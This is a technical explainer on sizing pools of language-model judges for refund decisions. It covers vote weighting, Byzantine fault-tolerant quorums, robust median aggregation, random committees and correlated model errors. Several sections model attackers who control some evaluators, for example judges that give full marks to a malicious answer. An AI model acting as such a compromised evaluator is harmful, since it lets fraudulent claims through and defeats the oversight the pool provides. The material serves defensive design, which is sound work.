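Suppose the shop has one evaluator that is right on 95% of claims and two that are right on 80%. The majority is right if both weaker evaluators are right (0.64), or if exactly one of them is right and the strong one agrees with it (0.32 × 0.95 = 0.304). The majority is therefore right on 94.4% of claims, slightly below the strong evaluator's 95% on its own.

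The strong evaluator is right while the other two are both wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038, and it is wrong while they are both right with probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. So when the other two vote against the strong evaluator, it is more likely to be right than they are, and the shop should follow it.

The general rule is to weight each evaluator by ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of being right, and choose the side with the greater total. Here the strong evaluator's weight is 2.94 and the other two have 1.39 each, or 2.77 together. Berend and Kontorovich credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the evaluators err independently, their accuracies are known, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives a more extreme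 example with five experts, of whom three are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. The best expert outweighs the other four combined, so that expert decides alone and the accuracy is 90%, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

Refund evaluators may also judge good claims more accurately than bad ones, or the reverse. The weight of an approval is then ln((1 − false-rejection rate) ÷ false-approval rate), and the weight of a rejection is ln((1 − false-approval rate) ÷ false-rejection rate). An evaluator that wrongly approves 2% of bad claims and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones has an approval weight of 3.7 and a rejection weight of 1.6, so its approvals should count more than twice as much as its rejections.

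Berend and Kontorovich provide another bound, which can be used to size a mixed pool. An evaluator that is right with probability p contributes (p − ½) × ln(p/(1 − p)). When votes are weighted optimally, the pool's error is at most exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of the contributions. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time contributes 1.32, about as much as three evaluators at 80%, which contribute 0.42 each. One at 90% contributes 0.88. The shop would need a sum of 13.8, which takes sixteen evaluators at 90%, so this bound also overestimates the number needed.

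### Weights based on too few tests

The weights depend on accuracies that the shop has to estimate, and the formula is most sensitive near 100%. An evaluator that makes no errors in its test has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, so it outvotes everyone else.

Suppose all nine of the shop's evaluators have a true error rate of 10%, and the shop tests each on 30 cases. The chance that a given evaluator makes no errors is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and the chance that at least one of the nine makes none is about a third. If exactly one makes none, it decides every claim alone, and the pool is wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.09%.

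Berend and Kontorovich's Bayesian version of the rule avoids infinite weights. In its simplest form, it adds one to each evaluator's counts of right and wrong answers before taking the logarithm. An evaluator with no errors in 30 test cases then gets a weight of ln(31/1) = 3.4, and one with three errors gets ln(28/4) = 1.9, so two evaluators with three errors each can outvote one that made none by luck.

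They also simulated pools of five experts to see how much testing the unadjusted log-odds weights need to outperform a more cautious rule, which weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half. The log-odds weights did better after about 13 test cases per expert in one experiment, but only after about 60 in another.

Small errors in the weights often do no harm, because a weight matters only if it changes which groups of evaluators can win. Abramowitz and colleagues note that five voters allow only seven distinct weighted majority rules. In their example, the optimal weights let the best expert decide alone and gave 90% accuracy, while rough weights that did not still gave 89.8%. Equal votes make sense for the shop, whose nine evaluators have similar test results. Weights would be worth using if one evaluator were clearly better than the rest on several hundred cases.

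### Accuracy below one half

If each evaluator's probability of being right, p, is below one half, a larger pool is more likely to reach the wrong answer. The majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the pool grows, a result that *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes in the jury theorem. If p is exactly one half, the majority is no better than a coin flip at any pool size.

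An evaluator can be wrong on most bad claims even when its overall accuracy looks good. The evaluator in the earlier example was right on about 92% of the shop's claims but approved 75% of the bad ones. A majority of nine evaluators like it would approve 95% of the bad claims.

An evaluator whose accuracy is below one half has a negative log-odds weight, so the best use of its vote is to reverse it. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of a sensor that has drifted so far from its calibration that it is reliably wrong. The refund evaluator's rejections are still informative, though, because it rejects 25% of bad claims and only 4% of good ones. A rejection is therefore about six times as likely if the claim is bad, and the shop could use the evaluator with a stricter threshold than a majority.

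### Why nine is a minimum

The nine evaluators are enough only if their errors are independent, and the errors of similar models, or of one model run repeatedly, usually are not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that majorities of model judges were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than its simulation of independent voting predicted. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time on one test with a single vote and 48.2% with five. If the five votes had been independent, each with 46.3% accuracy, the majority would have been right only about 43% of the time. Voting changed accuracy little because the votes largely repeated one another.

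Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence by running each call with a different random seed, and they mix model families to reduce shared errors further. They report an error correlation of about 0.08 between families, where 0 means independent and 1 means always wrong together. If each evaluator errs 5% of the time, their formula for correlated errors would allow up to about 4,000 pool errors per million, over a thousand times their target. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, uses the same jury formula to support larger appeal panels, but describes independence as an approximation that shared information can undermine.

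A smaller pool would be enough if errors offset one another, with one evaluator tending to be right where another is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rare. Unless the shop has measured such an effect, it should treat nine as the fewest evaluators that could meet its limits, and expect shared errors or a compromised member to raise that number.

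## Pool size when some evaluators are compromised

An attacker who controls one of the nine evaluators can push the pool past both of the shop's limits. The compromised evaluator approves the attacker's bad claims, so a bad claim reaches five approvals if only four of the eight honest evaluators (those no attacker controls) approve it by mistake. This happens in 5 cases per 1,000, five times the limit. The compromised evaluator can also vote to reject an honest customer's claim. Four honest errors are then enough to block it, so false rejections also rise to 5 in 1,000.

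The shop's fault model assumes one compromised evaluator, so nine are too few. The number it needs depends on who counts the votes and how often the honest evaluators err. Distributed computing has simple formulas for pool size that assume honest members never err, and the shop can start with these and then allow for its evaluators' mistakes.

### When one trusted party counts the votes

In the refund example, the shop's own software receives every vote and decides whether to pay. It acts as a single collector. Suppose at most f of the N evaluators are compromised and the honest ones always judge correctly. The compromised evaluators must not be able to approve a bad claim by themselves, so the threshold q has to be at least f + 1. They may also refuse to approve a good claim, so the N − f honest evaluators must be able to reach the threshold alone, and q can be at most N − f. Both conditions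 can hold only if f + 1 ≤ N − f, which gives

N ≥ 2f + 1.

The pool needs three evaluators to withstand one compromised member, five to withstand two, and seven to withstand three. At these sizes, the threshold is a simple majority.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives the same number for copies of a computer program, because most of the outputs stay correct after f failures. The paper also shows that f + 1 copies are enough if faulty machines only stop and never give wrong answers, since any answer that arrives is then correct. The smaller number doesn't suit language models, because they can give wrong answers.

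The 2f + 1 rule applies when every honest evaluator can check the answer and everyone concerned trusts the collector. Whoever controls the collector controls every result, however many evaluators vote. The shop can accept this because it runs the collector itself and pays the refunds. Parties that don't trust one another can use a smart contract as the collector, since the blockchain runs the same public code for all of them.

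### When the members must agree among themselves

Suppose instead that the shop, the courier and an insurer each run one evaluator and keep their own record of refunds, with no common collector of votes. Each accepts a result once it has two matching votes. The shop's evaluator approves a claim and the courier's rejects it. The insurer's evaluator is compromised and sends "approve" to the shop and "reject" to the courier. The shop now holds two approvals and records a refund, while the courier holds two rejections and records a refusal, and each can prove its version with signed votes.

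To prevent this, the threshold has to be high enough that two contradictory results cannot both collect q votes. Call a set of q signed votes for one result a certificate. If two conflicting certificates existed, each with q signers out of N members, at least 2q − N members would have signed both. Honest members never sign both, so at most f members could have. A threshold with 2q − N > f therefore rules out the conflict, and this is the same as

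q > (N + f)/2.

The compromised members may also stay silent, so q still cannot exceed N − f. The two conditions are compatible only if N > 3f, so the smallest pool is

N = 3f + 1, with q = 2f + 1.

To tolerate one compromised member, a pool needs four members and a quorum of three votes. Any two groups of three among the four share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the quorum as the f compromised members plus a majority of the honest ones, and any two majorities of the honest members overlap.

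Digital signatures reduce the requirement to 2f + 1 only when messages arrive within a known time. Over the internet, a member cannot tell whether a silent member is compromised or slow, so it has to decide after hearing from N − f members. Up to f of those may be compromised, because the silent ones may be honest. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) therefore gives 3f + 1 as the minimum when messages can be delayed without limit.

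Yin and colleagues also showed that only part of the system needs the larger number of servers. They separated the servers that agree on the order of requests from those that carry them out. Ordering takes 3f + 1 servers, but once the order is fixed, 2g + 1 servers can carry out the requests despite g faults, and the client accepts any result that g + 1 of them return. This saves money because the servers that carry out requests are usually the expensive ones. The shop, the courier and the insurer could use the same split, with four cheap machines keeping the shared record and three language models judging the claims. However, g + 1 matching replies guarantee a correct result only if uncompromised servers always produce the right output, and language models can be wrong even when uncompromised.

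Designers sometimes apply 3f + 1 to AI systems without considering who counts the votes. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running four AI modules in parallel to tolerate one fault. In one example, a self-driving car's central controller acts only when enough modules agree. If the controller is trustworthy, it is a single collector, and three modules would be enough to tolerate one compromised module. In another example, with five modules and one possible fault, they suggest acting once three or four modules agree. If the modules must agree among themselves, only the higher of those two thresholds is safe, because two groups of three could share just one module, which could be the compromised one.

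### A deployed case: Chainlink's reporting protocol

Chainlink runs networks of oracles that supply prices and other data to smart contracts. In *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0*, Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2025) describe a protocol that uses both kinds of counting. It assumes that fewer than a third of the n members are compromised, and they expect operators to run it with n = 3f + 1.

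In each round, one member acts as leader and gathers the others' observations. The members combine these into an outcome and exchange signed messages until more than (n + f)/2 of them have endorsed it. This threshold prevents two conflicting outcomes from both succeeding. The members then turn the outcome into a report, sign it and send it to the smart contract.

The contract checks only f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest, and an honest member signs only a report that follows from an agreed outcome. Breidenbach and colleagues chose the smaller number because checking signatures on a blockchain is expensive. They note that a single Ethereum transaction can cost tens or hundreds of dollars.

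| Members | Compromised members allowed | Votes to agree on an outcome | Signatures the contract checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 31 | 10 | 21 | 11 |

The last row is the largest network the software supported in early 2025. If f members are compromised and some honest members crash, the protocol may stop producing reports, but it still must not produce conflicting ones. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their fault model doesn't cover a software error that brings down every member at once.

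For prices, the protocol takes the median of at least 2f + 1 observations. If at most f members are compromised, they cannot move this median outside the range of the honest observations. If the median of 2f + 1 values were higher than every honest value, the median and the f values above it would all have come from compromised members, which would make f + 1 of them. The same argument works for a median lower than every honest value.

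This protection is weaker for yes-or-no questions. When two honest evaluators disagree about a refund, both "approve" and "reject" are within the honest range, and the compromised members can choose between them. Price oracles seldom have this problem because honest observations of a price differ only slightly.

### Adding honest mistakes

He and Yu extend the counting rules to epistemic faults, the honest evaluators' wrong judgements, by adding two numbers to f:

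- e is the largest number of honest evaluators that will approve the same bad claim.
- u is the largest number of honest evaluators whose votes will be unusable on a good claim, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or return something unreadable.

Both are numbers of votes, and neither includes votes from compromised evaluators. In the binomial formula, e stood for the error rate instead. He and Yu derive three conditions on the threshold.

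A bad claim can collect at most f approvals from compromised evaluators and e from honest ones, so it fails if the approval threshold q satisfies **q > f + e**.

The condition **q > (N + f)/2** prevents conflicting certificates, by the overlap argument above. Honest mistakes don't change it, because an honest evaluator that misjudges a claim still signs only one verdict. A pool with a single collector can drop this condition.

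The quorum q must satisfy **q ≤ N − f − u**. At least N − f evaluators are honest, and at most u of their votes are unusable on a good claim. The remaining N − f − u approvals must be enough to reach the quorum, because the compromised evaluators may withhold theirs.

Some threshold satisfies all the conditions only if the pool is large enough. With whole numbers, a single collector needs

N ≥ 2f + e + u + 1,

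and a pool whose members must agree among themselves also needs

N ≥ 3f + 2u + 1.

When e and u are zero, these become 2f + 1 and 3f + 1.

Suppose the designer expects at most one compromised evaluator, one honest false approval and two unusable votes, so f = 1, e = 1 and u = 2. A single collector needs 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 evaluators. The threshold must exceed 2 and cannot exceed 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, so it is 3. Half the pool can therefore approve a claim. This is safe because the collector applies one rule, paying if there are at least three approvals and not paying otherwise.

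If the members must agree among themselves, the pool needs 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 evaluators. The threshold must exceed 4.5 and cannot exceed 8 − 1 − 2 = 5, so it is 5.

He and Yu's pessimistic alternative, which counts mistaken evaluators as compromised, gives 3(f + e) + 1 = 7 evaluators instead of eight, but makes no allowance for unusable votes. Seven evaluators would need a threshold of five, and a good claim might get only four approvals. Allowing for two unusable votes in the same pessimistic way takes 3(1 + 2) + 1 = 10 evaluators.

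The condition against conflicting certificates works as long as no more than f members are compromised. The other two also require honest mistakes to stay within the limits e and u, so their guarantees are probabilistic. If each limit is exceeded in at most 1 case in 1,000, He and Yu's calculation gives at least a 99.8% chance that neither is exceeded.

The size of e also can't be determined from the votes alone. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes and identities can rule out bad approvals unless something else limits the honest evaluators' mistakes. Any useful rule approves a claim after some pattern of votes, and mistaken evaluators could produce the same pattern on a bad claim. The limit on mistakes has to come from tests on cases with known answers, or from an independent way to check the verdict.

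### Finding the size of the refund pool

The example above treated e and u as fixed, but they increase with pool size. Four honest mistakes on one claim would be surprising in a pool of five but not in a pool of fifty. The designer therefore has to guess a pool size, estimate e and u for it, calculate the size those values require, and repeat until the guessed and calculated sizes match.

In the shop's case, each honest evaluator errs on 10% of claims, and we assume for now that these errors are independent. The shop allows each kind of mistake in at most 1 case per 1,000, so e is the smallest number such that more than e honest evaluators err on at most 1 in 1,000 bad claims. The false-rejection rate, which includes unreadable answers, is also 10%, so u equals e.

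| Size tried | Honest evaluators | e and u | Size required (2f + e + u + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 4 each | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 5 each | 13 |
| 13 | 12 | 5 each | 13 |

The calculation gives a pool of 13 evaluators. The threshold must be more than f + e = 6 and at most 13 − 1 − 5 = 7, so it is 7.

The binomial formula confirms this result. With one compromised evaluator, a bad claim passes if at least six of the twelve honest evaluators err, which happens 0.54 times in 1,000. A good claim fails with the same probability. With eleven evaluators and a threshold of six, both probabilities are 1.6 in 1,000, and with twelve evaluators, no threshold meets both limits. Allowing for one compromised evaluator therefore raises the shop's pool from nine to thirteen.

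If the shop, the courier and the insurer had to agree without a common collector, they would need 3f + 2u + 1 = 14 evaluators and a threshold of 8. This is one more evaluator than the shop needs alone. The increase is proportionally small because most of the evaluators in the refund pool are there to outvote honest mistakes, which both designs have to do. With perfect evaluators, the same change would increase the pool from three to four, which is a much larger proportional increase.

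The next table repeats the single-collector calculation for other numbers of compromised evaluators.

| Compromised evaluators | Pool size | Threshold | Mistakes of each kind per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 19 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 21 | 11 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 0.42 |

Each compromised evaluator raises the required pool size by two or four members, about three on average. The increase would be two if honest evaluators never made mistakes. The pool needs the extra members because correct votes must outnumber the compromised votes and the honest mistakes combined.

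These sizes still assume independent errors. If several honest evaluators tend to approve the same bad claim, e is larger and the pool must be larger too. He and Yu recommend measuring e and u for the committee as a whole instead of calculating them from individual error rates, as in the table.

### How accurate the honest evaluators must be

An attacker also raises the accuracy that the honest evaluators need. In a large pool with a majority threshold, let α be the compromised fraction and p the probability that an honest evaluator is right. The compromised members always vote for the wrong answer, so on average a fraction (1 − α)p of all votes is right. The majority becomes more reliable as the pool grows only if this is more than half:

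p > 1/(2(1 − α)).

With no compromised members, this condition reduces to the jury theorem's requirement that p be above one half. If the members must agree among themselves, the honest approvals have to exceed (N + f)/2 instead of N/2, and the same calculation gives p > (1 + α)/(2(1 − α)).

| Compromised fraction | Minimum accuracy, single collector | Minimum accuracy, agreement among members |
|---|---|---|
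| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% | 61% |
| 20% | 63% | 75% |
| 30% | 71% | 93% |
| One third | 75% | 100% |
| 40% | 83% | Impossible |

The shop's evaluators are right 90% of the time, so a large enough pool with a single collector could withstand an attacker who controls up to 44% of it. The classical rule's limit of just under half applies only to evaluators that are never wrong. If accuracy differs between good and bad claims, the lower accuracy has to meet the minimum.

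A small pool can be unreliable even when its honest members exceed the minimum accuracy. If an attacker controls exactly a third of the members and the honest ones are 90% accurate, well above the 75% minimum, the shop needs 81 evaluators to keep the probability of each mistake below 1 in 1,000.

### Averages and medians of numerical scores

Some pools return numbers instead of votes. Suppose five evaluators estimate the cost of repairing a damaged lamp. Four honest ones say $48, $50, $51 and $53, and a compromised one says $10,000. The average is about $2,040, while the median is $51.

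Adding evaluators doesn't protect an average from a compromised one. With a thousand evaluators, the attacker's estimate counts for only a thousandth of the result, but the attacker can offset this by submitting a number two hundred times larger. *ROPOLL*, by Acharya and colleagues, proves that if model judges can return any number, one bad judge can shift a panel's average arbitrarily far, whatever the panel's size. Scores far from the truth can also occur without an attacker, such as when a program replaces unreadable answers with zeros.

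The median can withstand bad scores as long as a majority of the scores are honest, because the middle score is then either honest or between two honest ones. Once half or more of the scores are bad, the attacker can place the median almost anywhere.

Acharya and colleagues studied judges that score an answer on several criteria. They replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Taking an ordinary median for each criterion can miss a bad judge whose scores are plausible one at a time but not together. In their example, the right score is 2.5 out of 5 on each of two criteria, and the bad judge gives 0 and 5.

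Researchers tested panels of three models, drawn from 13 open models, on three sets of answers with reference scores, and corrupted up to half of the individual scores. In one test, they replaced 30% of the scores with random extreme values. On HelpSteer 2, a set of answers that people had rated from 0 to 4, a panel of small models had a typical error of about 1.45 when its scores were combined by averaging and 1.18 when they were combined with the geometric median. Mistral Large 3, which has about 18 times as many parameters as that whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

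When Acharya and colleagues corrupted 40% of the scores with extremely large numbers, the typical error was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. This is the most dramatic result, but it is less useful to a designer because the scale ran from 0 to 4. A simple range check would have rejected most of the corrupted scores, and even an error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale. At that rate of corruption, two or more of the three judges are corrupted in about 35% of cases, and no median is reliable in those cases. On a fixed scale, one compromised member of a pool of N can move the average by at most the length of the scale divided by N, which is 7.7 points for 13 evaluators scoring from 0 to 100.

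The median also starts to lose accuracy before half the scores are bad. Acharya and colleagues show that if the honest scores all lie within some distance of the truth, the geometric median's error is at most a certain multiple of that distance. The multiple is 1.03 when 20% of the scores are bad, 1.3 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which some language models answer a question and others score each answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores with the geometric median and picks the answer with the highest combined score. Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added compromised ones that gave full marks to a malicious answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six compromised evaluators, but chose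 the malicious answer when there were seven.

Jo and Park attribute the failure with seven of fifteen evaluators compromised, still a minority, to exceeding the method's limit. But the paper gives two limits. One formula allows (n − 1)/2 compromised evaluators, which is seven of fifteen, while another requires fewer than that. The mathematics of the geometric median suggests a different explanation. Seven identical scores pull the result toward a single point with a strength of seven. The eight honest scores pull away from that point with a combined strength of eight only if they all lie in the same direction from it. If they are scattered over the five criteria, their pulls partly cancel, and the result can land exactly on the attackers' scores.

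A single total score has only one direction, so no such cancellation occurs. In the totals that Jo and Park list for the eight honest evaluators, the two best answers, both correct, never scored below 66, and the malicious answer never scored above 39. If seven compromised evaluators had been added, the ordinary median would still have favoured the correct answers, with 66 for each of them and 39 for the malicious one. This was only one question, and the malicious answer was easy to recognise because it contained inserted advertisements and altered numbers. A subtler one could have received higher scores from honest evaluators and won with fewer compromised evaluators.

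### Drawing a committee at random

A system with many evaluators can draw a random committee for each claim. This costs less than asking everyone, and an attacker who controls a few evaluators cannot be sure that any of them will vote on a particular claim. The committee's members are different evaluators, so the number of compromised ones follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If K of M evaluators are compromised, the probability that a committee of n contains exactly k of them is

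C(K, k) × C(M − K, n − k) ÷ C(M, n).

Suppose the shop has access to 50 evaluators, of which an attacker controls five, and draws 13 with a threshold of seven.

| Compromised members drawn | Probability | Bad claims approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 28.6% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 13 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 53 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 187 |

Thirteen members was the right size for a committee with one compromised evaluator, but 39% of these committees contain two or more. Weighting each row by its probability gives about 3 wrong approvals per 1,000 bad claims, three times the limit. More than a third of that risk comes from committees with three compromised members, although they make up 9% of draws.

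A committee of 17 with a threshold of nine lowers the average to 0.7 per 1,000. A pool that had to meet the limit with all five compromised evaluators voting would need 25 members, so the random draw saves eight votes per claim. However, the guarantee holds only on average over the draws, not for every committee. A fraudster who could see the committee before filing a claim would wait for a favourable one, so the shop should draw the committee after the claim arrives.

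Blockchains use the same method on a much larger scale. *The Power of Random Choice* (Granström and Olsson, 2026) describes systems in which each participant runs a private lottery and the winners can later prove that they won, so an attacker doesn't know who is on the committee until its members act. The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses whom to control before the draw. An attacker who could bribe members or break into their systems after the draw would need to corrupt only the committee. Algorand, a cryptocurrency, limits this risk by replacing the committee after every step.

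These systems need far larger committees than a refund pool because they assume more attackers and tolerate far fewer failures. In earlier work cited by Granström and Olsson, the expected committee size is about 4,800 when 30% of participants are malicious, the allowed failure probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, and honest members must form a majority of the quorum. The number of participants matters much less, since reducing it from a billion to 100,000 lowers the committee size only to about 4,600.

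For systems that need just one honest member in the quorum, Granström and Olsson reduce the expected committee size from 828 to 249 and the quorum from 481 to 74. Their calculation treats the quorum as a random selection from the committee. But a committee of 249 has about 75 malicious members on average, enough to fill a quorum of 74 if an attacker can decide whose votes count. To address a server that withholds votes, they require each participant to receive a minimum number of votes, but they find that some of their smaller settings have no workable minimum. A refund pool would need more than one honest member in any case, because a single honest evaluator may be wrong.

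Gearbox, a design for blockchains that divide their work among many committees, uses smaller committees that may fail to reach a decision, and draws a new one when that happens. The shop could do the same when too few evaluators answer. It shouldn't redraw every time a claim is rejected, because each new committee would give a bad claim another chance to pass.

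## Shared errors and the limit they place on pool size

Two pools can have equally accurate members but very different reliability. Suppose each pool has nine evaluators, and each evaluator is right on 90% of claims. In the first pool, each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of error on every claim, so the majority is right on 99.9% of claims. In the second, all nine fail on the same 10% of claims, so the majority is right on 90%, the same as a single evaluator, and would be no more accurate with a thousand such members.

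The sizes calculated so far for the shop, nine evaluators or thirteen with one compromised, are correct only for the first pool.

### Random seeds and independent votes

Some designers argue that copies of one model behave like the first pool. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, a 2025 post by a researcher at GenLayer, makes the fullest case. GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators use language models to settle questions of interpretation. A language model picks its words partly at random, using random choices set by a number called the seed. The post argues that copies with separate seeds cast independent votes, just as two rolls of the same loaded die are independent. Patel and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify their pool sizes.

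The argument is correct for a single fixed claim. Suppose a model approves a particular forged receipt 80% of the time. Each of nine copies then independently has an 80% chance of approving it. Independence doesn't help the shop, because a majority of the nine will approve the forgery 98% of the time.

Across many claims, the votes are no longer independent, because the shop doesn't know in advance which claims will mislead the model. A better comparison is a bag of dice, each loaded differently. Somebody draws a new die for each claim, and all the copies roll it. If the first roll is a six, the die is probably loaded towards six, so the second roll is more likely to be a six too. Likewise, if one copy approves a bad claim, the claim is probably misleading, and the other copies will probably approve it too.

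*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a standard formula to split the dependence between two evaluators' errors into two parts. The first is the dependence that remains when the cause of error, such as a misleading document, is known. The second arises because the cause raises both evaluators' error rates at once. Separate seeds can remove only the first part.

The second part can cancel nearly all the benefit of voting. Suppose a model errs 82% of the time on a tenth of claims and 2% of the time on the others, which averages to 10%. A majority vote of nine copies would be wrong on 9.9% of claims, while the binomial formula, applied to the 10% average, would predict 0.09%.

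The post treats bias as a separate problem and suggests giving the copies different prompts. It also says that the votes converge on the validators' majority view, which may be wrong. Its argument therefore supports the claim that verdicts are stable, so a second committee of the same kind would usually decide the same way. But the shop needs correct verdicts, and a bias shared by all the copies makes their errors dependent.

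In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Combining three votes from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from one model.

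### Error correlation and the effective number

If r is the error correlation, two evaluators with error rates p₁ and p₂ both err on the same claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that accept the same false statement. The first term is the overlap independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap. For two of the shop's evaluators, each with a 10% error rate, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. Both approve the same bad claim 1% of the time if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1.

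The shop can calculate r from its calibration set. Suppose two evaluators each approve 30 of 300 bad claims. If their errors were independent, both would approve about three of the same claims. If both approve 12 of the same claims, the joint rate is 4%, and r is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.33. The shop should calculate r separately for bad claims and good ones, because evaluators that approve the same bad claims may not reject the same good ones.

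For a whole pool, the correlation determines how much the share of mistaken evaluators varies from claim to claim. With n evaluators, error rate e and average correlation r, the variance of that share is

(e(1 − e) ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

A pool of m independent evaluators would have a variance of e(1 − e) ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of evaluators:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

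| Error correlation | Effective number in a pool of nine | Limit for a pool of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, even a pool of 1,000 evaluators has fewer than five effective members.

### The nine-judge experiment

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured the effective number for a panel of nine model judges from seven model families. In the main task, drawn from the MNLI dataset, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as the truth. Kohli divided the pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed about them, and drew equally from each third to make a test set of 1,000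 pairs.

The judges' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error patterns but voted independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B.

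All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

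| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers barely changed the result on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and the predicted accuracy. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and the last four added only 0.22. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro made the panel slightly more accurate.

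The exact figures may not apply to refund claims. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, judges that all choose the second label count as sharing an error, even though their reading may be sensible, and this could inflate the correlation.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the shared error, however. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. The effective number was the lowest of the four datasets on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence datasets, about twice the figure for the models.

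Newer models also share errors. Chen tested pools that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found average correlations of 0.53 on mathematics problems, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. Until the shop has measured its own correlation, it should expect one roughly in this range.

### Why the effective number cannot size a pool

The effective number of evaluators, 2.18 for a pool of nine, describes only how much the share of mistaken evaluators varies. A majority of nine is wrong when at least five members err on the same claim, and pools with the same variance can differ greatly in how often that happens. Using 2.18 as the pool size in the binomial formula therefore does not reliably give the majority's error rate.

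Compare two possible pools for the shop, both with nine members and a threshold of five:

- On 22.5% of bad claims, exactly four evaluators err, a different random four each time. On the rest, nobody errs.
- On 3.3% of bad claims, all nine evaluators err. On the rest, each errs independently 6.9% of the time.

In both pools, each evaluator errs on 10% of bad claims, every pair has an error correlation of 0.31, and the effective number is 2.6. The first pool never approves a bad claim, because the mistaken evaluators are always one vote short. The second approves 3.3% of bad claims, 33 times the shop's limit.

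The first pool is artificial, but Chen proves that in any group of three or more, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the members are wrong together. He and Yu make the same point in their work on honest quorums. The shop therefore has to count how many bad claims in its calibration set deceived one evaluator, how many deceived two, and so on up to nine.

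Pairwise correlations can lead to an underestimate of how often all the models in a pool fail together. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The discrepancy grew from nothing for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

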